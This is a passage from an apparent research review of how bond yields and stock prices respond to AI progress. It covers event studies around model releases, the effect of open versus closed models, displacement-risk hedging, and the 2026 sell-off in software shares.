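Extinction and complete abundance therefore have the same effect on a bond, so its yield can't be used to distinguish between them. They also cut the price of every other asset with the same payment date by the same percentage. In the earlier two-state example, a 1% chance of extinction lowers the share's price from 87.5 to 86.6, so it still costs 92% as much as the bond. If the ratio between two such prices changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else as well.

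The effect on long-term rates is also smaller than one might expect. If p is the chance of either extreme before a bond matures in T years, and nothing else changes, the bond's yearly rate rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ T:

| Chance of either extreme before the bond matures | Added to a ten-year rate | Added to a thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
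| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Ordinary growth can have nearly the same effect. After ten years of growth at 30% a year, consumption is almost 14 times higher, and with γ at 2 an extra dollar is worth about half a percent of what it is worth today. A 50% chance of such a boom within thirty years would therefore add only about two percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a larger boom would add little more.

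Other forces can easily hide a change of that size. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which is as much as a 25% chance of either extreme would add to a thirty-year rate. Christensen and Rudebusch still call the cause of that rise a puzzle.

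## What have bond markets done when new AI models appeared?

Interest rates change for too many reasons to show what investors think about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked only at the weeks around new model releases. If a release changes what investors expect from AI, and they think AI matters for growth or survival, long-term bond yields should move. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so it falls when the price rises. Yields fell around the releases, whereas the simplest theory predicts that good news about growth would raise them.

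### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. On each date Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four laboratories because their models ranked near the top most often on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

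After new AI models were released, yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fell on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still down six weeks later. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a thirty-year bond with a single payment at the end by about 3%. Yields also fell on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so a change in expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

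Simple averages are hard to trust here because the releases bunch together, with sixteen of the 30 in 2025. A window of 30 trading days on either side of a release covers 61 days. Thirty such windows add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression:

yield change today = sum of α_j over all releases j days away + noise

Here α_j is the typical yield change j days after a release, or before it if j is negative. If one model came out four days ago and another yesterday, the regression models today's change as α₄ + α₁. Adding up the αs across the window gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up.

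### Could it be chance?

Plenty of other news moved bonds in these years. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. To see how often ordinary news would produce falls this large, Andrews and Farboodi reran the regression 5,000 times, each time on 30 random trading days, with the same number in each year as the real dates. The p-value is the share of these runs that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one.

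Random dates don't cluster the way releases do when laboratories react to one another. So in a second test, the researchers kept the real release dates and shifted the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires a long stretch of data after the last release, so they could use only 22 of the dates.

They also separated good news about AI from bad. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,900 people have predicted when a general AI system will first appear. Around 17 of the releases the median forecast moved earlier, and around the other 13 it moved later. The p-values below allow for the fact that the researchers tested twelve bond series and had twelve chances of a lucky result:

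| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is moderate. Only one of the four p-values is below the usual 5% threshold, and it doubles to 0.078 after allowing for the choice between two windows. The evidence for the 17 faster releases is much stronger.

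Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the groups differ, since a significant result for one and an insignificant result for the other don't prove that they do. They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. With 15-day windows the rankings matched well, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and a corrected p-value of 0.003 for all series. With 30-day windows the correlation dropped to 0.22 and the p-value rose to 0.441.

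Slower progress did not raise yields, although it should have if faster progress lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases contained some good news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. But that probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023 and can hardly rise further, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the earliest models.

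Yields also start to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to the new model. Some outsiders see models early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Rumours may spread earlier than that, but something unrelated to AI could also be pushing yields down before releases.

Several checks make the obvious coincidental explanations less likely. Leaving out any single date barely changes the results, though leaving out some combinations of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. The falls in long-term yields around the faster releases stand out from the changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. The falls remain after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

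### Two bonds that pay on the same date

A lower chance of extinction or of complete abundance would also reduce yields, but it would not change the price ratio of two bonds with the same payment date. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared Treasuries with TIPS.

Suppose a Treasury and a TIPS each make one payment in twenty years, and today the Treasury costs 40 and the TIPS costs 60. If the chance that money will still matter by then rises from 80% to 84%, both prices rise by 5%, to 42 and 63, and the ratio between them stays at 0.667. If investors instead expect inflation to be 0.1 percentage points a year lower, only the Treasury's price rises, to 40.8, and the ratio rises to 0.68.

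Around the 30 releases, this ratio rose for bonds with maturities of nine years or more. The rise was marginally significant at nine years and more clearly significant at longer maturities. A lower chance of an extreme outcome therefore can't be the full explanation, but it could be part of it, because a fall in expected inflation would move the ratio whatever else was happening to both prices.

### What investors would have to believe

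In a model with complete markets and one average consumer, Andrews and Farboodi then calculate how much beliefs would have to change to produce these falls. They use TIPS forward rates, the real interest rates that today's prices imply for lending that starts ten years from now. As in the earlier interest-rate formula, these rates rise with expected growth (multiplied by γ) and with the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, and fall as uncertainty increases.

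The whole curve shifted down by 0.098 percentage points, a lower value than in nearly 99% of the random draws, with almost no tilt. More doubt about the lasting growth rate would instead have lowered the most distant forward rates most, because such doubt compounds over time. With risk aversion of 2, the even shift implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of each.

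These estimates have changed. Andrews and Farboodi presented the first version in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), which they revised that September under the present title.

| Version | Release dates | Laboratories | Fall in yields | Fall in chance of extreme outcome | Fall in growth, if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15, in 2023–24 | Five, with DeepSeek | Average above 12 basis points | 0.132 points | 0.066 points |
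| September 2025 | 15, in 2023–24 | Five, with DeepSeek | Median above 10 | 0.208 points | 0.104 points |
| July 2026 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 | Four | Average above 10 | 0.098 points | 0.049 points |

The latest version also changes some dates. It moves xAI's Grok 1.5 from March 2024 to May, and for OpenAI's o1 it uses the September preview instead of the December release. The direction of the result stayed the same after all these changes, but the researchers interpreted it more cautiously. In July 2025 they wrote that new models may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. A year later they concluded that they could not determine from their data what investors had learned.

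The caution is justified, because the totals are implausible. Over 30 releases, the model implies that expected growth fell by 1.47 percentage points or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. For the chance to fall that far, investors in November 2022 would have had to put it at 2.9% or more a year for the period after the first decade. That alone would have added about two points to the thirty-year real rate, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

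The growth number looks more reasonable, but it assumes that a point of growth moves interest rates by two points. In Chow and colleagues' international data, rates moved by closer to half a point. At that ratio, the 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 5.5 points, and investors can't have thought that the US economy would start shrinking every year. Their beliefs may have recovered between releases, in which case the totals overstate the lasting change. Or yields may have fallen for reasons other than those the model assumes.

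### Four explanations

Each explanation for the falls also has consequences for other assets. Some entries below follow directly from the theories, and those marked "probably" are looser inferences.

| Why yields fell | TIPS yields | Corporate yields minus Treasury yields | Cost of insurance against US default | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors expect less growth | Fall | Probably rises | Probably rises | Probably fall |
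| Wealth shifts to people who save a lot | Fall in the long run | No clear change | No clear change | Probably rise |
| Households can't insure against AI | Fall | Probably rises | No clear change | Unclear |
| Government debt gets safer | Fall | Rises | Falls | Probably rise |
| Found around the 17 faster releases | Fell | Fell slightly, perhaps by chance | No lasting change | No clear change |

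Lower expected growth does not explain the fall in yields well. Forecasters thought these models showed faster progress, and neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia lost value around the releases. Investors could believe that AI will replace workers without making the economy much more productive, but then they should also worry about companies' ability to repay their debts. That worry would tend to raise corporate yields, which instead fell along with Treasury yields.

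In Caballero's model, the saving of capital owners pushes the interest rate down. Once the economy has settled, the rate is:

interest rate = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake, and ρ is impatience. If ρ is 4% and θW is 0.25, the rate is 3.2%. If their wealth doubles, the rate falls to 2.7%.

Andrews and Farboodi cite this as a reason for good AI news to lower yields, and Caballero emphasises owners' rising saving in the abstract of the January 2026 version. In the July revision, however, Caballero states that the interest rate rises during the boom because firms compete for funds to build. It falls only after the new capital is in place, and only if investors stay optimistic until then. News that makes the boom more likely should therefore raise short-term real rates and lower distant ones. But around the faster releases, TIPS yields fell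 most at short maturities.

Maresca's explanation relies on incomplete markets. Suppose shareholders consume 30 and everyone else consumes 70, and both groups expect AI to change these amounts to 45 and 68. Total consumption rises by 13%. With risk aversion of 2, the price of a safe bond would fall by 22% if it depended on total consumption. But the other households expect to consume slightly less, so the bond is worth 6% more to them. If shareholders have no bonds left to sell and can't borrow, these households set the price.

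This explains falling yields without pessimism about growth. But it should also make investors demand higher returns for holding risky assets, and there is no sign of that in corporate bonds. The fall in yields may also be too large for this explanation. The abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution describes the effect on bond yields as muted at every maturity, even with fast adoption. Yields fell by an average of 10 basis points per release, over 30 releases, which is not obviously muted.

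### A bet on the tax base

The explanations so far treat Treasuries as safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields fall because AI makes the US government a better borrower. Future tax revenue minus future spending ultimately backs its debt, and growth affects revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for ten years, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion on programmes such as pensions and health care.

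Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value, and lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points. An extra half a point would raise the debt's value by $6.5 trillion, and debt would then reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

By this arithmetic, a small change in investors' expectations would be enough to produce the observed fall in yields. Kung and colleagues found that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days for the releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's list. If an extra 0.1 percentage points of expected annual growth corresponds to 70 basis points, each release would have raised expected growth by only 0.013 percentage points a year. The conversion is rough, because the same post also gives the effect of an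 extra 0.1 points as 101 basis points and reports two values, 1.07 and 1.53, for the percentage rise in revenue when GDP rises by 1%.

Kung and colleagues also argue that bondholders should welcome uncertainty about AI. In their model, one percentage point more growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while one point less lowers it by 87%. If both outcomes are equally likely, the value rises by about 10% on average.

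But the government owes its bondholders fixed payments. Once they are sure to be repaid, any further revenue goes to taxpayers, so a boom can't double the value of the bonds, but slow growth could cost bondholders a great deal. They therefore seem to lose from uncertainty about growth rather than gain from it. Nominal bonds could still gain real value in a boom if consumer prices fell, but TIPS could not, and TIPS yields fell as well.

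The theory also depends on investors seeing some risk in Treasuries, since debt that is already perfectly safe can't get safer. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that the extra price investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has eroded, even though the Federal Reserve and regulators still treat them as safe. If so, good news could make Treasuries look safer to investors.

AI may help the budget less than ordinary growth does, though. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that effects specific to AI could offset more than half of the gain. Income would move from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly. People who lost their jobs would need support, and retired people might live longer. Congress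 could also use the gain to cut taxes. Kung and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

If AI news made government debt safer, insuring against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the price of five-year credit default swaps, which provide this insurance. Treasury yields should also have fallen further than corporate yields, but they didn't. Neither test is decisive, because default swaps don't pay out if the government erodes its debt through inflation, and AI news could also have made companies safer.

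### Open and closed models

Almost all the releases in these studies were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, adding developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. These are the changes in thirty-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after:

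| | Treasuries | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Down 13–18 basis points | Down 7–10 |
| Open models | Up 11–15 | Up 7–9 |
| Gap between them | 27–30 | 15–18 |

When open and closed models are counted together, the effect on Treasury yields is close to zero. The rises roughly offset the falls, so the totals are no longer implausible. This also weakens the case that AI progress itself lowers yields, because open and closed models use much the same technology.

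The gap between the two is more reliable than the rise around open models. The gap's p-value for Treasuries is below 0.01, while the rise has p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. The rise is also harder to tell from chance when Björkegren uses medians instead of averages. Björkegren divided the releases by the model's performance, its distance from the best model of the day and the direction of the Metaculus forecast, and compared Chinese open models with others. None of these distinctions consistently mattered. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, although the two lists of models differ a lot. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around faster releases, but the fall was less significant.

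If the difference is real, theories about who gets the gains can explain it most easily. A closed model brings profits to one developer and its shareholders, who may save much of them. An open model lets thousands of other firms build their own systems, and they may need to borrow to do it. Competition from open models could also leave more of the gains with workers and customers, who would then have less reason to hold safe bonds. The safer-debt theory is harder to fit to the difference, because the government collects taxes on growth from either kind of model. It would explain the difference only if open models produced less growth, or growth that is harder to tax.

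### Yields in 2026

Treasury yields have risen, whatever happened around model releases. Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields* reports that in May 2026 the thirty-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007. By early June yields had fallen somewhat but were still higher than at the start of the year, according to Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). In September, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) described long-term yields as reaching multiyear highs.

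These yields are nominal, so part of the rise may compensate for inflation. The highest thirty-year yield since 2007 would be a little over 5%. If investors expect inflation of slightly more than 2%, the real yield is roughly 3%, compared with 1.6% at the end of 2022. That is a large increase for the bond market, but 3% is still far below the 31% in Chow and colleagues' example of explosive growth.

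AI probably contributed to the rise by increasing current borrowing and spending, whatever investors think about the distant future. Data centres add to the demand for funds, although Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, notes that a fall in housing investment has offset this for now. People whose shares have risen are also spending more, and the build-out is pushing up some prices. Productivity gains might eventually slow inflation, but there was little sign of that by August.

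The way firms borrow also affects bond yields. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, describe how AI adds to the long-term, fixed-rate debt that investors have to hold. Technology companies sell long bonds directly. Private lenders often charge a floating rate, but when a swap converts it to a fixed rate, someone else in the market has to take on the long-term interest-rate risk. Investors want a higher yield to hold more of this risk, which raises Treasury yields too.

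According to MSCI, this effect is strongest when investors treat a technology company's bonds as nearly equivalent to Treasuries. That has become less true since AI borrowing sped up in autumn 2025, and many of these companies now pay a wider spread over Treasuries than before.

The government is also a much bigger borrower. Morgan Stanley's estimate of outside funding for data centres works out at about $0.4 trillion a year. A federal deficit of 6% of GDP is about $1.9 trillion a year, nearly five times as much.

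## Why might AI shares be expensive, and what risk do they carry?

A Treasury bond makes fixed payments, but a share pays whatever profits the company distributes. News about AI can change a share's price by changing those profits or by changing how heavily investors discount them. If dividends grow at a steady rate:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (safe interest rate + risk premium − dividend growth)

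Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year and its dividends grow by 3% a year. If the safe rate is 3% and investors want another 5% for bearing risk, the share is worth $5 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05 − 0.03) = $100.

### Why growth doesn't lift every share

If AI added two percentage points to dividend growth and nothing else changed, the price would rise to $167. But faster growth may also raise interest rates:

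| Rise in the safe rate | Share price |
|---|---|
| None | $167 |
| 1 point (the ratio in Chow and colleagues' data) | $125 |
| 2 points | $100 |
| 4 points (the simplest theory, with γ at 2) | $71 |

Competition can also pass the gains to customers. Suppose a firm charges $120 for a tax return that costs $100 to prepare, and AI cuts the cost to $50. If only that firm has the AI, its profit rises from $20 to $70. If every rival has it too, the price may fall to $70, leaving the firm with the same $20 profit as before.

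New firms may take the profits instead. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) attributes a significant part of the growth in total stock-market value to companies that enter the market. If total profits grow by 5% a year but newcomers take 3% of the existing firms' share each year, today's firms will earn only 54% of all profits in twenty years, and their profits will have grown by less than 2% a year. Someone who owns the whole market today doesn't own the newcomers and has to pay for their shares.

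### One share, two investors

The risk premium depends on who is buying. Take an AI share that pays 1 if there is a boom and nothing otherwise, and suppose the chance of a boom is 5%. With γ at 2 and no impatience, its value to an investor is 0.05 × (consumption in the boom ÷ consumption today)^(−2):

| Investor's consumption in the boom | Value of the share today | Expected return at that price |
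|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.0125 | 300% |
| Stays the same | 0.05 | 0% |
| Halves | 0.20 | −75% |

The AI share is a risky asset for an investor who gets rich in the boom, because it pays when money is least useful to them, but it is insurance for a worker who loses a job to AI. The worker would pay sixteen times as much for it as the investor would, and would accept losing money on it on average, as people do with fire insurance.

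If these two people each consume 1 today and can trade freely, the winner will sell the worker claims on the boom until both expect to consume 1.25 in it. This insurance costs the worker only about 2.4% of a year's consumption. The share is then worth 0.032 to each of them, less than its average payoff of 0.05, so both see it as risky. AI shares can therefore stay expensive as insurance only if something prevents this trade.

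### Displacement risk

Investors may be unable to buy a stake in the winners from AI because those winners have no shares to sell yet. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) introduced the idea of displacement risk, the risk that new technology moves income away from a given worker, firm or investor even as total output grows. In the paper's model, each new generation includes entrepreneurs whose products raise total output but take customers from existing firms and make older workers' skills less valuable. Older people would like to buy a stake in future entrepreneurs' companies, but can't because those companies don't exist yet.

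The discount factor therefore has to follow the people who are alive today. In a simple version:

discount factor = β × (growth in total consumption × share that today's people keep)^(−γ)

Suppose total consumption rises by 3%, but today's people keep only 95% of their former share of it. Their consumption falls by about 2%. With γ at 10 and β at 1, the discount factor based on their consumption is 1.24, whereas one based on total consumption would be 0.74. The people who own shares are therefore worse off, even though the national accounts show growth.

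Faster innovation hurts "value" firms, which earn most of their profits from existing products, and helps "growth" firms, which get much of their value from products they haven't invented yet. Investors hold growth shares as a hedge against their own losses from innovation, so they accept lower average returns on them. But the market consists of existing firms, which as a group lose from innovation just when their owners do, so investors demand a higher premium for holding the whole market.

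*The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, tested this with US household spending. As the theory predicts, growth shares tended to do better relative to value shares in years when older cohorts' share of total consumption fell. Between 1984 and 2003, the yearly change in that share had a correlation of 0.27 with the return on value shares minus the return on growth shares. The same return difference had a correlation of −0.01 with growth in total consumption. With risk aversion (γ) set at 10, the model produces an equity premium of 4.0%, against 6.1% in the data, and a gap of 6.4% between value and growth returns, against 8.1%. These results are encouraging, but a correlation of 0.27 over about twenty years is weak, and a risk aversion of 10 is high.

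*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) extends the idea to people of the same age. An inventor can keep part of the profit from an idea by bargaining for pay or founding a company, so even shareholders in an innovative firm don't get all of it. Inventors also can't sell claims on their future ideas. When patents suggest that new ideas have become more valuable, inequality tends to rise, the market to do worse, and growth shares to beat value shares.

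### Hedging a leap in AI

The July 2026 version of Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* applies displacement risk to a sudden leap in AI. An AI system generated all of the paper except the preface and most of one appendix, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand.

In the main example, as described earlier, the leap raises total consumption by half but leaves the typical household consuming 25% less. AI companies' share of listed companies' dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also rise by half, AI dividends grow 3.2-fold and other listed companies' dividends grow 1.2-fold. The household therefore values AI shares for paying a lot when it is poor. The results below are the price of a share per dollar of yearly dividends:

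| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that a leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to buy AI shares as a hedge. Extinction risk makes this hedge less valuable because nobody collects dividends after extinction.

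The high prices depend on the household being unable to buy private AI capital. If it could buy enough to keep its share of total consumption, it would be 50% richer after the leap. With a 1% yearly chance of a leap, the model's equations then give a price of 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others, so the gap nearly disappears. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 opened part of this private capital to the public. If Chen's theory is right, more such listings should make existing AI shares less valuable as insurance.

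The model explains the gap in valuation between two groups of shares better than it explains how expensive shares are overall. The S&P 500 trades at about $100 per dollar of dividends, far above any value in the table. The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth accounts for part of that.

A bigger problem is that the AI owners in the model don't trade listed shares. In reality, founders and early investors often own listed AI shares and could sell them to worried households at these high prices. As in the two-investor example, such sales would reduce the premium. The theory also assumes that the people who set share prices are the ones who lose from AI. People with few savings may need the insurance most, but they can't buy enough shares to raise Nvidia's price much.

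### Blocking AI, or sharing it

A household that can't insure itself may want to stop AI altogether. In one example, a leap in AI is more than twice as likely to make the household richer as to make it poorer, and blocking AI would permanently reduce its consumption by 1%. With risk aversion (γ) of 10, the household would still block AI, but it would let AI go ahead if it could buy the private capital.

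Chen says the general proposition behind this example holds only if there is no risk of extinction. The paper gives extinction a score of zero, but its formula for well-being gives every level of consumption a negative score, so extinction ranks above living at any level of consumption. The point about uninsured losses still holds when extinction is left out, and it means some opposition to AI could be a sensible response to a lack of insurance.

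Government transfers could replace the missing insurance. Suppose the household consumes 70 of a total of 100. After the leap the total is 150, but the household gets only 52.5 and AI owners get 97.5. A 30% tax on the owners raises about 29. Even if 27% of that is wasted, the household receives about 21 and ends up with about 74, slightly more than the 70 it had before.

If a much larger leap raises total consumption tenfold and halves the household's, the same tax and waste leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption. Chen's paper concludes that explosive growth makes the case for transfers compelling. But the smaller leap already produces enough to cover the household's loss, so the case doesn't depend on explosive growth. It depends more on whether a government could collect the tax. The model assumes that AI owners wouldn't respond by moving abroad, hiding income or building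 less.

Promised transfers would also lower the price of AI shares, because households would need less insurance from the market. Without transfers, the larger leap makes AI shares so valuable as insurance that the model's pricing formula gives no finite price. No household could pay an unlimited price, so the model is least reliable for the most extreme outcomes.

### When booms make shares riskier

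The argument reverses if shareholders get rich in an AI boom. In Wachter and Wachter's model, everyone shares the gains, so shares pay most when people need money least. This raises the equity premium by about three percentage points if AI becomes the whole economy. Because investors in the model discount profits more heavily than before, a high share price has to come from high expected profits.

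Chen's assumptions imply the opposite sign. With a 1% yearly chance of a leap and no extinction risk, they give an expected return of 7.3% on AI shares, 9.9% on other listed shares and 10.4% on a safe bond. The equity premium is negative because all listed shares act as insurance. The returns are too high, as in most models of this kind, but their ranking is clear.

| | Shareholders' own consumption in a leap | Listed companies as a group | Premium on innovative companies | Premium on the whole market |
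|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | Rises | Gain | Higher | Higher |
| Gârleanu and colleagues | May fall | Lose ground to newcomers | Lower | Higher |
| Chen | Falls | Gain | Negative | Negative |

The theories disagree about whether the people who set share prices would lose from a leap in AI, and whether today's listed companies would gain from it. If listed companies lost out to newcomers while their owners also lost income, a broad index fund would be a poor hedge against AI. In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022), more disruption makes existing listed shares riskier for this reason.

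AI could also destroy companies directly. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that Wachter and Wachter cover only the upside. In the 2026 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues find an ambiguous effect on the equity premium, partly because AI that pursued the wrong goals could wipe out the value of shares.

### What AI-exposed shares have earned

Investors who bought the shares most exposed to AI have done very well. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures the use of more than 400 AI models through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different developers' models. It combines the weekly growth in text processed, money spent and active users into one index, then measures how closely each company's share price moved with that index.

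From January 2024 to April 2026, the fifth of companies most exposed to this index beat the least exposed fifth by 0.604% a week, or about 31% a year before compounding. Controlling for semiconductor returns when measuring exposure reduced the gap to 0.35% a week, so a rally in chip shares doesn't fully explain it. The gap was larger for exposure to closed models (0.52%) than to open ones (0.23%). Among developed markets it was 0.10%, and in emerging markets it was small enough to be due to chance.

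Borri and colleagues see this as evidence that investors demand extra return for AI exposure, which would contradict the hedging theory. They also suggest that investors may have changed their minds during these two years about which companies would profit from AI. The second explanation seems more likely, because a risk premium of 31% a year would be about five times the historical equity premium, and investors would have had to know in advance that they could expect such a high return.

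A change in beliefs could easily produce returns this large even if AI shares are insurance. In Chen's model, if investors raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a leap from 0.5% to 1%, AI shares would rise by 71% and other shares by 20%. Anyone measuring returns during that change would conclude that AI exposure pays well, although AI shares would have a lower expected return than other shares from then on.

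New model releases give some support to this reading. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over the five days around releases from leading developers. But the gap was still 0.34% a week outside the release weeks, so any change in beliefs must have been mostly gradual.

Earlier evidence suggests smaller effects. Borri and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang in which, after ChatGPT appeared, companies whose workers did more of the tasks AI could help with gained about 5% relative to others. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms* (2025) finds that portfolios built on AI patents outside the technology industry earned 0.19 to 0.32% a month more than their risks would explain, or roughly 2 to 4% a year.

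### Do AI investments make a company riskier?

Investors can remove much of a single company's risk by owning shares in many companies, so they mainly care about the risk that remains. The usual measure of this remaining risk is beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023, revised October 2025) uses job advertisements and about 535 million employee profiles to identify which US companies hired AI specialists between 2010 and 2018.

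A company's beta rose by 0.05 for each additional standard deviation of growth in its share of AI workers. At an equity premium of 5%, investors would want only a very small extra return, 0.25% a year, to hold its shares. The increase in beta was 0.08 on days when the market did better than usual and 0.04 on days when it did worse. It was also larger on days with a lot of AI news. Spending on robots, other information technology or research had no similar effect.

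The extra risk therefore seems to come from the chance to launch new products, which is worth most in good times, rather than from less stable businesses. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) find in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* that companies investing more in AI had steadier sales, earnings and cash flows.

These companies also started to move more like growth shares, which should earn lower returns if displacement theory is right, but their higher beta should raise their returns. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, similarly finds that AI opportunities lower expected returns while uncertainty about regulation raises them. All the hiring data come from before ChatGPT, so the balance of these effects may be different now.

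### Do the shares pay when workers lose?

The hedging theory holds only if AI-exposed shares gain when AI displaces workers. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. It measured how each company's shares moved with the use of AI agents, then tracked 34.8 million US job advertisements.

When a company's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its rate of job advertising grew 2.1% less over the next six months and 3.2% less over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The difference was concentrated in junior jobs. So investors seem to favour some companies that will need fewer new workers when agents spread.

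This is the direction the theory predicts, but it isn't yet the kind of loss that would make AI shares valuable insurance. Advertised wages didn't fall, and a missing job advertisement does much less harm than a 25% fall in a typical household's consumption. Shares more exposed to agents also haven't earned clearly different returns, although the data cover a short period.

### The fall and recovery of software shares

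AI can displace listed companies as well as workers. After Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, in January 2026, software companies lost $285 billion of market value in one day, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI代理服務興起衝擊訂閱模式 多檔軟體股價昨日重挫* (2026). Investors feared that customers who pay for software per user would need fewer subscriptions or have agents do the work instead. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou in which companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of Cowork's plugins.

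StockStory's *nCino, JFrog, and Guidewire Software Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) reports that by 22 June, Salesforce's shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year and Adobe's about 49% over twelve months. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture had just fallen nearly 20% in a day after it cut its forecast and blamed AI for weaker demand.

The fear then faded. In September, Hindustan Times' *AI Is Disrupting Software Companies—but Not as Fast as Many Feared* (2026) described Salesforce and Workday as financially strong. In October, US software shares as a group reached their highest level of the year as investors expected better earnings, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) had already called the sell-off a misguided panic.

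Strong current earnings don't prove that the sellers were wrong. In the $100 example at the start, the first five years of dividends account for only $21 of the price, and one healthy quarter is little guide to profits in 2035. The formula gives a 43% fall if investors permanently cut expected annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. But such a large change in long-run expectations, followed by a recovery within months, suggests that investors had very little idea how much AI would hurt these companies.

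### Insurance or optimism?

Investors may expect too much from AI, and even a small error can make shares very expensive. If a share will pay a $5 dividend next year, dividends will grow by 5% a year and investors require an 8% return, the share is worth $167. If investors expect 6% growth instead, they will pay $250. An error of one percentage point raises the price by half, which is more than the hedging premium in Chen's model when the yearly chance of a leap is 0.5%.

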